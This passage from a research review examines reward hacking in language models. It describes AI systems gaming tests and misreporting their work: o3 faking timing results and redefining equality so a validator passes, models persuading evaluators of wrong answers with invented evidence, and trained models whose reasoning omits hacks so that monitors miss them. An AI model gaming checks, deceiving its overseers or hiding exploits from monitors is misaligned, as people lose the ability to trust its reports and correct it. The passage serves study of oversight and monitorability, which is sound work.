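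During this work, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers would rate worst. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model learned to write such text in natural English. The error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Taken literally, a reversed penalty rewards a model for moving away from the prior, which should have produced gibberish, so it's unclear why the text stayed fluent. The incident is therefore poor evidence of what a working KL penalty does. The fluency didn't hide the problem, since one sample would have revealed it, but the researchers were asleep while the model trained and found out only afterwards.

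The models trained to summarise Reddit posts and news articles had a less obvious fault. They had mostly learned to copy, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for posts and 98% of the time for articles. Yet labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. A baseline that copied the first three sentences beat the trained models in 55% of comparisons for posts and 60% for articles.

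Copied sentences are fluent because a person wrote them, and they are usually true to the source. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 post summaries and 30 article summaries from the model that copied, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. So labellers had a good reason to like copying, and they had been instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Even so, the researchers concluded that the labellers were not applying the standard they had intended. They suspected that some labellers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

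The team failed to detect and penalise the copying during training. A program that compares each summary with its source would find it immediately, but only if someone thought to run one. Asking the same labellers to evaluate the finished model wouldn't help, because they would use the same shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues warned that such an evaluation shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those labellers.

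The starting point strongly affected how much the models copied. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and its copies were accurate, so reward training reinforced them. When reward training started instead from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries, the resulting models copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for posts and 30% for articles. Their summaries read more like a person's own work, but only 11 of 30 were accurate for posts and 20 of 30 for articles. Here the more human-like writing contained more errors, and they were harder to spot than copying because the models often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences.

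### Wrong answers that people accept

Training a model on a reward that no person checks can produce text that people would reject. For example, the summaries from a 2017 model trained on word overlap with reference summaries became barely readable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite this example in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and ask whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used human judges, whereas Gao and colleagues had used a second reward model instead.

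In the first task, a model read a passage from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program for a problem from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

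For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of answers and arguments on this task and the other on chatbot users' general preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other.

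The policies were 7-billion-parameter models first trained to imitate example answers or programs. Wen and colleagues say they then followed common RLHF practice, but they don't report a KL coefficient, so it is unclear how close training kept the policies to their starting points.

The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

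| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These are increases of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Overall approval also rose, by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators put in no less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions for both models, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF.

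The models already invented evidence before RLHF, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and after RLHF it was more convincing. One answer about open-access publishing included made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The arguments also contradicted themselves less often after RLHF, and their faulty reasoning about causes was harder to spot. These answers are consistent with the worry that fluent, human-like text can hide reward hacking.

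Fluent, human-like style explains the programming results less well. After RLHF, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to follow. Evaluators resorted to writing tests, and the programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier, imitation-trained model's wrong answer to the same problem passed 58.3%. Evaluators could easily find the mistake in the earlier program because its structure was clear. The code that fooled them was less readable, so good, human-like style didn't hide the error in this case.

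Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors with a probe, a classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Other researchers had used this kind of probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger was present. It gave flawed programs a higher score than sound ones 99.3% of the time on that model, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. This may be because the RLHF models often didn't represent their answers as wrong, which would have left no sign of dishonesty for the probe to detect.

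### Was the prior or the reward responsible?

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for actual correctness, based on whether the answer was right or the program passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' false positives rose much less than under the flawed reward. Since the starting models were the same, the flawed reward probably accounts for much of the increase in misleading answers.

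The missing control is an experiment that keeps the flawed reward fixed and varies the prior. For example, researchers could train several copies of a model with different KL penalties and ask people to judge the wrong answers from each. If a stronger penalty made wrong answers more convincing at the same level of proxy reward, that would be evidence that closeness to human text hides hacking. So far, we know only that the starting model could already write fluent arguments with invented evidence, and that reward training made them more persuasive.

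*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports a more basic problem in the experiment's code. During training, the code cut each passage so short that between 86% and 88% of the questions became impossible to answer, according to GPT-4o. The reward models never received the passage. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except persuasive writing.

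When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, each resulting model gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This hack is hard to see in a single output because each argument might persuade a reader, but someone who read fifty of them would soon notice that the answer almost never changed.

They then reran the version with the general reward model. This time they used a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, and they gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared.

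But the hacking was also absent in a second run, which kept the newer model but cut the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy in that run stayed near chance but didn't fall as the proxy reward rose, so the missing information can't fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators struggled to read.

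Members of the original team replied to the critique in its forum version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. Withholding it from the reward model is a reasonable way to model a hurried judge, but that is not a reason for the policy to lack the passage too.

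The human results still show that people given a few minutes can accept most of such a model's wrong answers. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model when the policy has the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about it.

### Visible artefacts in newer models

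Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied deception in Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. Their prompts gave a model sensitive facts followed by a user's question, and the training data paired a truthful reply with a deceptive one. A lie detector read the original model's activations and flagged suspicious replies. A simulated labeller chose the lie over the truth about 73% of the time when the detector missed it and about 12% when the detector flagged it. A policy could therefore earn more reward by telling lies that the detector missed. An adaptive KL penalty kept each policy's divergence from its starting model at about 0.15.

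The researchers used GPT-4o to check batches of replies for odd punctuation, repeated tokens, nonsense and formulaic writing. In the Llama models, obvious text artefacts were rare, and GPT-4o mostly found stock phrases, such as "Certainly" at the start of a reply. The patterns were strongest in the smallest Qwen model, where nearly all replies began with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you".

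Many of those formulaic Qwen replies were truthful, so a reader who took the pattern as a sign of lying would have raised many false alarms. The Llama models' more natural replies included lies. In the final test, 34% of replies from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest were lies that the detector missed, even though it was set to catch 99% of lies in its training.

In one example, the model was assisting an activist called Sarah and knew that her personal data had leaked to the company she was protesting against. When asked how preparations were going, one trained model praised the speakers, the media coverage and the plan, but didn't mention the leak. Someone reading the exchange would notice the omission only if they also saw the sensitive facts the model had. The lie detector flagged this reply but missed another that also left out the leak while warning about police patrols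 and counter-protesters.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two possible causes of the deception that escaped the detector: how often the starting model already deceived in this way, and how strongly the reward model favoured such lies. The two effects did not clearly differ in size in twelve of fourteen sets of experiments, and the reward model mattered more in the other two. This comes closer than Wen and colleagues' experiment to separating the prior from the reward, but the starting models weren't pure imitators of human text because they had already trained on replies that the simulated labeller chose, some of which were lies. The comparison also measured how much the models deceived, and no human judges tested whether a more human-like starting point made the lies harder to spot.

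## Do pretrained models say so when they hack?

Someone who can't find a hack in a model's answer may still find it in the reasoning the model wrote first. A pretrained model writes that reasoning in human language because it learned to write by imitating people. This is probably the strongest reason to expect an imitation prior to make hacking easier to detect, but it helps only if the reasoning mentions the hack.

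### Why the reasoning might reveal a hack

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. For a longer chain of steps, it has to write intermediate results as text and read them back. Korbak and colleagues compare this text, called the chain of thought, to working memory.

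This limit comes from the architecture, so it would also apply to a transformer that had never seen human text. The prior matters because it gives the tokens their ordinary meanings. Without it, a model might store its intermediate results in a code nobody could read.

The usual way of training reasoning models also helps reveal hacking, because the reward often depends only on the final answer and so doesn't penalize a plan to cheat that appears only in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reasoning may therefore contain information that training has discouraged the model from putting in its answers. They cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward.

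It is unclear how many of these models needed to write down their plans. Some may just have had a habit of thinking aloud, which Korbak and colleagues consider a less reliable basis for monitoring. For example, a penalty on long reasoning could teach a model to skip steps it doesn't need to write.

### Models that described their hacks

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes giving OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a range of programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already computed. o3's program searched the software that was calling it, found the stored answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it seemed to run almost instantly.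 A comment in the code called this a "shortcut path".

In another case, o3 redefined "equal" so that every comparison with the correct answer would succeed. It explained that this would "make the validator believe every element matches". Anyone who read these transcripts would know what o3 was doing, even if they couldn't follow the code.

o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. o3 wasn't training on these scores, so METR treats the hacking as evidence of habits learned in earlier training.

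These explanations appeared in o3's visible output. METR also wanted to check the hidden chain of thought, so it wrote a classifier prompt, which OpenAI ran on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI shared the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 random cases from the rest. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed hacking in terms very similar to the explanations in the output. The reasoning was terse and often not in full English sentences, but people and the classifier could still interpret it.

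A hack that neither the reasoning nor the output described would probably have received a low score, so we can't tell from this sample how common such hacks were. METR thinks its counts may be far too low. On runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it compared inspecting unusually high scores with having a language model read the transcripts. Both methods caught the same two hacks, but the first missed two others and the second missed one.

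METR contrasts these models with the boat-racing agent, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented and so could not have known that it was cheating. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. A pretrained model can therefore describe its own exploit as a violation, and a monitor can look for such descriptions. This ability didn't stop o3 from hacking in 14 of 20 attempts at a version of one task that described the work as helping scientists, with real-world consequences.

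### How much imitation the reasoning needs

Two DeepSeek models learned to reason after different amounts of imitation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining on web pages and e-books, without supervised examples of how to reason. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the right places. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore did little to keep R1-Zero close to its pretrained starting point over 10,400 steps.

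R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that it switched because most of the pretraining text was in those two languages. If so, the mixing came partly from the imitation prior, and someone who knew both languages could still follow much of the reasoning. Some passages sounded quite human. In one, the model interrupted its algebra to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

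The second model, R1, received further imitation training before its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's reasoning on thousands of problems and kept examples with correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. After learning to imitate these examples, R1 tended to write "I", whereas R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or avoided the first person.

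DeepSeek chose a first-person style to make the reasoning more engaging for users, so the style isn't evidence that the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek acknowledges that the style may elicit "unwarranted trust".

The effect of the supervised start also faded. DeepSeek trained a smaller model from the same kind of examples, with and without an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. Adding the reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered the model's score on a coding benchmark. Human examples were not enough to keep the Diplomacy agent DNVI's play human-like either.

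R1 and R1-Zero both began with an imitation prior, so comparing them can't show what a model without one would do. They also differed in more than imitation, because R1's later training included a safety reward based on the reasoning as well as the answer. Korbak and colleagues warn that this kind of reward may make the reasoning less faithful. DeepSeek did not test whether either model would mention a reward hack. It did find reward hacking when it used a learned model of helpfulness as the reward, but it inferred this from performance on programming problems, which fell as the reward rose, and not from the reasoning.

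### When the reasoning stops being readable

Heavier reinforcement learning can produce text much harder to read than a mixture of two languages. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Jose, who found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages considerably harmed performance, which suggests the models were using them.

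Sullivan and Koller also show a fragment of reasoning from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a readable remark about the final code. A monitor could easily tell that this was strange, but not whether it described a hack. Milder examples need only a little translation. For instance, a Claude model's "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means only owners can merge.

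Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only the final answer puts no limit on how far a model's language can drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't make correct answers less likely. Supervised training on a fixed set of examples does limit drift, because the model has to keep assigning reasonable probability to those examples. These results show how much drift is possible under each kind of training, but they don't predict how much will occur.

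They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that better monitoring may be impossible without worse performance. This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because they measure drift as the KL divergence of human language from the model, which includes the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly half the time and a model does so 99% of the time, with perfectly readable reasoning. The answers alone contribute 1.61 nats of drift. If the model makes only one error in a million, they contribute 6.2 nats, and the figure keeps growing as the error rate approaches zero.

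Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if people usually reason wrongly about a problem, a model can't keep their reasoning and give the right answer without changing what the words mean. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary English, which people could read even if they seldom reason that way themselves.

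Their experiments support a narrower claim. They trained three small pretrained models on school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or supervised examples. They then cut off each model's reasoning at different points, hid the question, and asked other language models to guess the trained model's answer. If the reasoning was easy to follow, the other models should guess correctly without seeing all of it.

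Reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than supervised training in the Llama and Gemma models, but there was almost no difference in the Qwen model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma began with very low scores and had to learn more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when reinforcement learning has to discover new behaviour rather than strengthen behaviour the prior already supports.

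Each Llama and Gemma run also seemed to drift in its own direction. Models from other reinforcement learning runs were worse at following a run's reasoning than supervised models were at following one another's. A monitor trained in the same way as the policy might therefore not follow its reasoning any better. However, all these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and even after reinforcement learning Gemma solved only 12% of the problems. Muddled reasoning would also score badly on this test, so low legibility doesn't necessarily mean that a model had developed a private language.

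If the same pattern holds for reward hacking, familiar exploits should be the easiest to spot in a model's written reasoning. A model that has seen many programmers special-case tests can plan to do the same in language it already knows. An exploit that no person has described would be more likely to require new behaviour, and the model's language might change as it learns that behaviour.

How well a monitor can check reasoning also depends on the monitor's ability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether small models can find mistakes in the reasoning of larger ones. On problems that most of the larger models got wrong, a small monitor's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 0.630 for reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B but only 0.470 for the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A stronger model's reasoning can therefore be harder for a small monitor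 to check than a weaker model's, even if both models write in English.

### Readable reasoning that misleads

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied reasoning that was easy to read but argued for the wrong conclusion. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions, in five settings. One setting rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. The other four rewarded it for always preferring one kind of option, such as a safe choice over a risky one, or a smaller immediate payoff over a larger later one.

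Howe and Carroll then gave the trained model a written "constitution" with instructions to do the opposite of what it had been trained to do. The model increasingly ignored these instructions and wrote reasons why its choice complied with them, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. In one case, the model wrote that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and lead them to combat racism.

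Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. Its rating was within one point of a researcher's in 46 of the 50 examples checked. The ratings got worse over training in all five settings.

Howe and Carroll then tested whether the reasoning misled a monitor. The original Llama model judged whether each answer followed the constitution, first with the reasoning and then without it. They counted the violations it caught from the answer alone but approved when it also read the reasoning. These cases became more common as training continued. With Gemini as the monitor, there were only 0 to 2 such cases among about 60 examples, and they did not increase over training.

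The count includes only cases in which the reasoning misled the monitor, so it doesn't show whether reading the reasoning did more harm than good overall. But it shows that a monitor can be better off ignoring the reasoning. As a precaution, a developer who relies on a small, cheap monitor could have it judge the answer before it sees the reasoning.

The experiment was not a direct test of reward hacking, because the model learned what its reward was meant to teach. The conflict came only when the researchers changed the instructions. Their main prompt also asked the model to judge the right response before working through the constitution, which may have encouraged it to defend a choice it had already made. A stricter prompt reduced the violations but usually did not remove the upward trend.

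Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. If a model reaches its answer through a distorted argument and writes that argument down, the text is faithful but can still mislead. A human prior may help by making the argument readable, but it may also encourage motivated reasoning, because human text contains many examples of people justifying what they wanted to do anyway. The experiment didn't include a model without such a prior, so it can't show how much of the motivated reasoning came from imitation.

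### When reinforcement learning makes reasoning more informative

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models, with 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, rewarding them for correct or properly formatted answers but not for transparency.

Most of their tests inserted a hint into a question and asked a monitor to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. The monitorability score was the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it cleared. If it caught 80% and cleared 70%, the score would be 0.56. The table gives average changes for the two models on selected science, code and general questions. The second column gives the largest gain in the first 300 steps, and the third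 gives the score's change after that peak.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of task | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and training only on mathematics or science produced no further gain after step 300. Instruction-following tasks and a varied mixture worked best. Adding 600 steps of instruction following after training on the other tasks raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64, and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. The improvement depended on the data, and science training made the larger model harder to monitor on code and on tests of whether it was deliberately underperforming.

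Models that performed better did not reliably give more informative reasoning. Training the smaller model on hard mathematics problems gave an average monitorability score of 0.21, while training it on easy ones gave 0.39. Doubling the maximum response length lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. Hard problems and long responses are common in training advanced reasoning models, so the early gains in monitorability may not last there.

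The reason for the gains is also uncertain. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability tended to rise as responses became more predictable and as the model attended more to the prompt, but not with greater attention from the answer to the reasoning. A model might therefore mention a hint because it was following the prompt closely, even if its written reasoning didn't produce the answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

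As a check, they altered the conclusion of the model's reasoning and saw whether its answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the hint tests for the larger model but were less consistent for the smaller one. Neither test involved an exploit that the model had learned in order to gain reward, and a model might be less likely to mention such an exploit than a hint.

### Reasoning that the hack needs

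Many of the results that seem to conflict involve different kinds of reasoning. In studies such as Chen et al. (2025), researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that models often used them without saying so. Emmons et al. (2025) argued that models could answer such questions without written reasoning, so the chain of thought could be a justification for an answer the model had already computed internally. They also argued that when a task does require written reasoning, that reasoning is much easier to monitor.

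METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) later found evidence for this distinction. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice. Howe and Carroll believe their tasks did not require a chain of thought, so their results may not apply to hacks that require long planning.

A model may not need all of a long chain of thought to reach its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the internal states of nine open models to estimate when they settled on an answer. The models often settled before their written reasoning reached that answer, then kept writing plausible steps. A monitor that reads those later steps may learn little about why the model chose its answer.

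*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may need written reasoning for a task but not for the part that a monitor is meant to detect, so it isn't enough to ask whether the task needs written reasoning. The paper defines four levels, which the table applies to hypothetical behaviour by the coding agent.

| Level | What needs the written reasoning | Example |
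|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perhaps nothing | The agent copies six expected results into if-statements |
| 1 | The answer, but not necessarily the hack | The agent works out an unfamiliar file format, then copies the results |
| 2 | The hack, perhaps mixed with other work | A tendency to favour the visible tests affects which cases the agent considers |
| 3 | Several consecutive steps mainly about the hack | The agent works out how the grader stores marks and how to change them |

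Bürger and colleagues tested the lower levels by giving the model Qwen3-8B difficult prediction tasks, including diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records. They counted reasoning as necessary for the correct answer if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that answer without reasoning. They then removed one item from a patient's record and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis.

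Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers it gives with the item, or 20%, depend on the item. If the model's reasoning mentions the item's influence in fewer than 20% of those answers, some of that influence is unreported. This method can detect unreported influence across many responses, but it can't identify which responses were affected.

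In the cases Bürger and colleagues analysed, a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never wrote in its reasoning that either had affected the diagnosis, although it needed to reason in writing to reach it. Bürger and colleagues didn't count repeating the patient's details as acknowledging their influence, because models often start by listing every detail.

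They also checked whether the item influenced the answer only at the end of the reasoning. They took reasoning written without the item, found the point where the model had settled on its answer, and inserted the item while keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This produced only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The item therefore seems to have influenced the answer mostly by changing the course of the reasoning, though the reasoning didn't acknowledge this.

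These were ordinary medical details, not attempts to cheat, and the models in the study had at most 31 billion parameters. But a learned preference for passing visible tests could influence a coding agent similarly. The agent might reason sensibly about dates and holidays while considering only the cases that earn marks, and a monitor looking for an explicit plan would find nothing to flag.

Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable when a behaviour requires enough consecutive steps of its own, provided that the model keeps writing legibly and training hasn't taught it to hide those steps. The steps may still contain mistakes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) finds that correct answers to school mathematics problems often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, even without pressure to hide anything. A monitor might therefore recognise that a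 model is investigating the grader but get a wrong account of how the exploit works.

o3's graphics-chip hack probably needed several such steps, since the model had to work out where the scoring software kept the answer and how the timer worked. The coding agent could copy six expected results with almost no planning, so the absence of a confession would say little about whether it had cheated.

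## Can a penalty for leaving the prior stop a model mentioning its hacks?

A model that can hack without writing out a plan may still mention the hack out of habit, and training can remove the habit while leaving the hack. A KL penalty may contribute to this, even though designers use it partly to keep a model's writing readable. The penalty discourages the trained model from departing from its starting point, usually in its reasoning as well as its answer. A starting model that learned mostly from honest work seldom writes about cheating, so the penalty also slightly discourages the trained model from mentioning a hack.

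### The same training with and without the penalty

The most direct evidence comes from two rounds of experiments at UK AISI. The first was an attempt to repeat, with openly available models, an Anthropic study which found that models that learned to hack coding tests also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, took programming-contest problems, removed those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, and left three known weaknesses in the test software. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit early with the success code, or add a configuration file that the test software loads automatically and that can change the results.

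The system prompt described the hacks in detail, told the model not to use them, and told it to keep its reasoning faithful to its output. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests, whether or not it hacked them, and 1 point for putting its reasoning in the right format. In the June follow-up, UK AISI says the problems were so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them, so a model could rarely earn the 4 points without hacking.

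Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, setting the penalty weight β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. All four models learned to hack under most of these settings. Olmo 32B learned faster when the penalty was weaker. With β at 0.02, Olmo 7B learned to hack under six versions of the instructions, soonest when it was asked to hack.

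By contrast, an ordinary KL penalty kept a small model from ever using a loophole in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. That model had to find its loophole by chance, whereas the UK AISI prompt described the hacks explicitly. A penalty also failed to help in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on a weak judge's scores. Hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every KL weight from 0 to 0.1.

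The models reasoned differently when trained with the penalty. Without it, Olmo 32B generally wrote that it was going to hack and then did so. With β at 0.02, it more often wrote about solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway. In the working-days task, such a model might reason carefully about weekends and public holidays, then submit a program that exits before the first test runs. Two runs of Olmo 7B differed in the same way, though they hacked at similar rates. Golechha and colleagues did not yet claim that the penalty was the cause, because they had compared too few runs.

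In June they repeated the Olmo 32B comparison with three random seeds, changing only the penalty. The reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. With one seed of another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, the reasoning was unfaithful about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

A language model judged whether the reasoning matched the code. The unfaithfulness rate counts both hacks that the reasoning didn't mention and hacks that the reasoning planned but the code didn't carry out. But in a model that has learned to hack most of the time, most mismatches will be unmentioned hacks.

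Because of the penalty, a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss these hacks. The exploit itself was no subtler, though, and anyone who read the code would easily recognise a program that exits before the tests run. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the code could even use the mismatch as evidence of hacking, since honest work seldom pairs a careful algorithm with code that ignores it.

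The GPT-OSS models behaved differently. On reading their transcripts more closely, the team found that these models had learned to write two consecutive passages of reasoning and described the hack in one of them. UK AISI attributes this to the training OpenAI had already given the models, which meant they were not pure imitators when the experiment began. The Olmo models in these runs had been through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

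### What a mention costs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the KL penalty for a single token yₜ as approximately

β · [ ln π(yₜ) − ln π₀(yₜ) ],

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. Suppose the reasoning reaches a point where the model will either start on an algorithm or announce that the program should exit early. If the prior would make the announcement one time in 1,000 and the trained model makes it 90% of the time, the announcement adds a penalty of 0.02 × ln(0.9/0.001), or about 0.14. The words that follow add little, because the prior would write much the same after such an announcement.

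That is small next to the 4 points for passing the tests. If the model could find the hack only by writing about it, the points would easily outweigh the penalty for mentioning it. But if it can hack without writing about it, it earns the 4 points either way, so even a small penalty favours leaving the mention out. UK AISI reports that the KL term made up roughly 2% to 3% of the total training loss, and cites Vassoyan et al. (2025), in which a contribution of 1% was enough to bias a model and limit its exploration.

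To see how often hacks need written reasoning, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several sets of tasks with known exploits and had them answer without reasoning first. The models could almost always produce the exploit. UK AISI notes that these models would not usually hack on such tasks, so the test shows that they can hack without reasoning but gives little evidence about whether they would choose to.

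This account leaves out part of the penalty, which also covers the code. A hack is more surprising after an honest plan than after an announcement. Suppose the prior announces a hack in 1% of its attempts and then carries it out 90% of the time, but hacks only one time in 1,000 after an honest plan. A policy that always hacked would then have one of these divergences:

| How the policy hacks | Reasoning | Code | Total |
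|---|---|---|---|
| Always openly | 4.6 nats | 0.1 nats | 4.7 nats |
| Always silently | 0.01 nats | 6.9 nats | 6.9 nats |

Silent hacking has the larger total penalty. The reward depends only on the code, so the formula for the best policy multiplies the probabilities of open and silent hacks by the same factor. Open hacks would stay about nine times as common as silent ones, as they are under the prior, whatever the value of β. In theory, then, a KL penalty leads to mostly silent hacking only if the prior's rare hacks are mostly silent.

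The prompt told the models not to hack, which may have made them especially unlikely to announce a hack. Golechha and colleagues also noticed that models that were still learning to hack often tried to solve the problem in their reasoning and then hacked anyway.

Another possibility is that the training algorithm never weighs the two parts of the penalty together. The team built on an open implementation of GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. GRPO code usually computes the KL term separately for each token, so each term pulls its own token toward the prior regardless of what comes later. If the team kept this design, announcing a hack would add 4.6 nats to the penalty on the reasoning and get no credit for removing 6.8 nats from the penalty on the code. The test reward would keep the model hacking, but nothing would keep it announcing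 the hacks. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right.

UK AISI also measured where the divergence occurred. The reasoning diverged much less in a run where it was unfaithful than in one where the team had rewarded faithfulness. This fits both explanations but is weak evidence for either, because reasoning that still reads like the prior's will have low divergence whatever the cause.

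### Causes other than the penalty

The starting model's habits could produce unfaithful reasoning without any penalty. A model that learned from worked solutions may keep writing them after the code it produces has changed. UK AISI thinks this may apply to Qwen, which it suspects had been fine-tuned on correct reasoning for similar problems. This explanation does not fit Olmo, whose reasoning was faithful when there was no penalty. If UK AISI is right about Qwen, initialisation alone can hide hacking from a monitor that reads the reasoning.

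Memorisation is another possible cause. The same three hacks worked on every problem, so a model could learn one and use it without reasoning about it. UK AISI rejects this as the main cause because Olmo could memorise the same hacks when trained without the penalty, yet still described them. But memorisation may be necessary, if not sufficient. Every run used hacks that worked on all problems, so the experiments can't show whether the penalty would stop a model mentioning its hacks if it had to adapt them to each problem.

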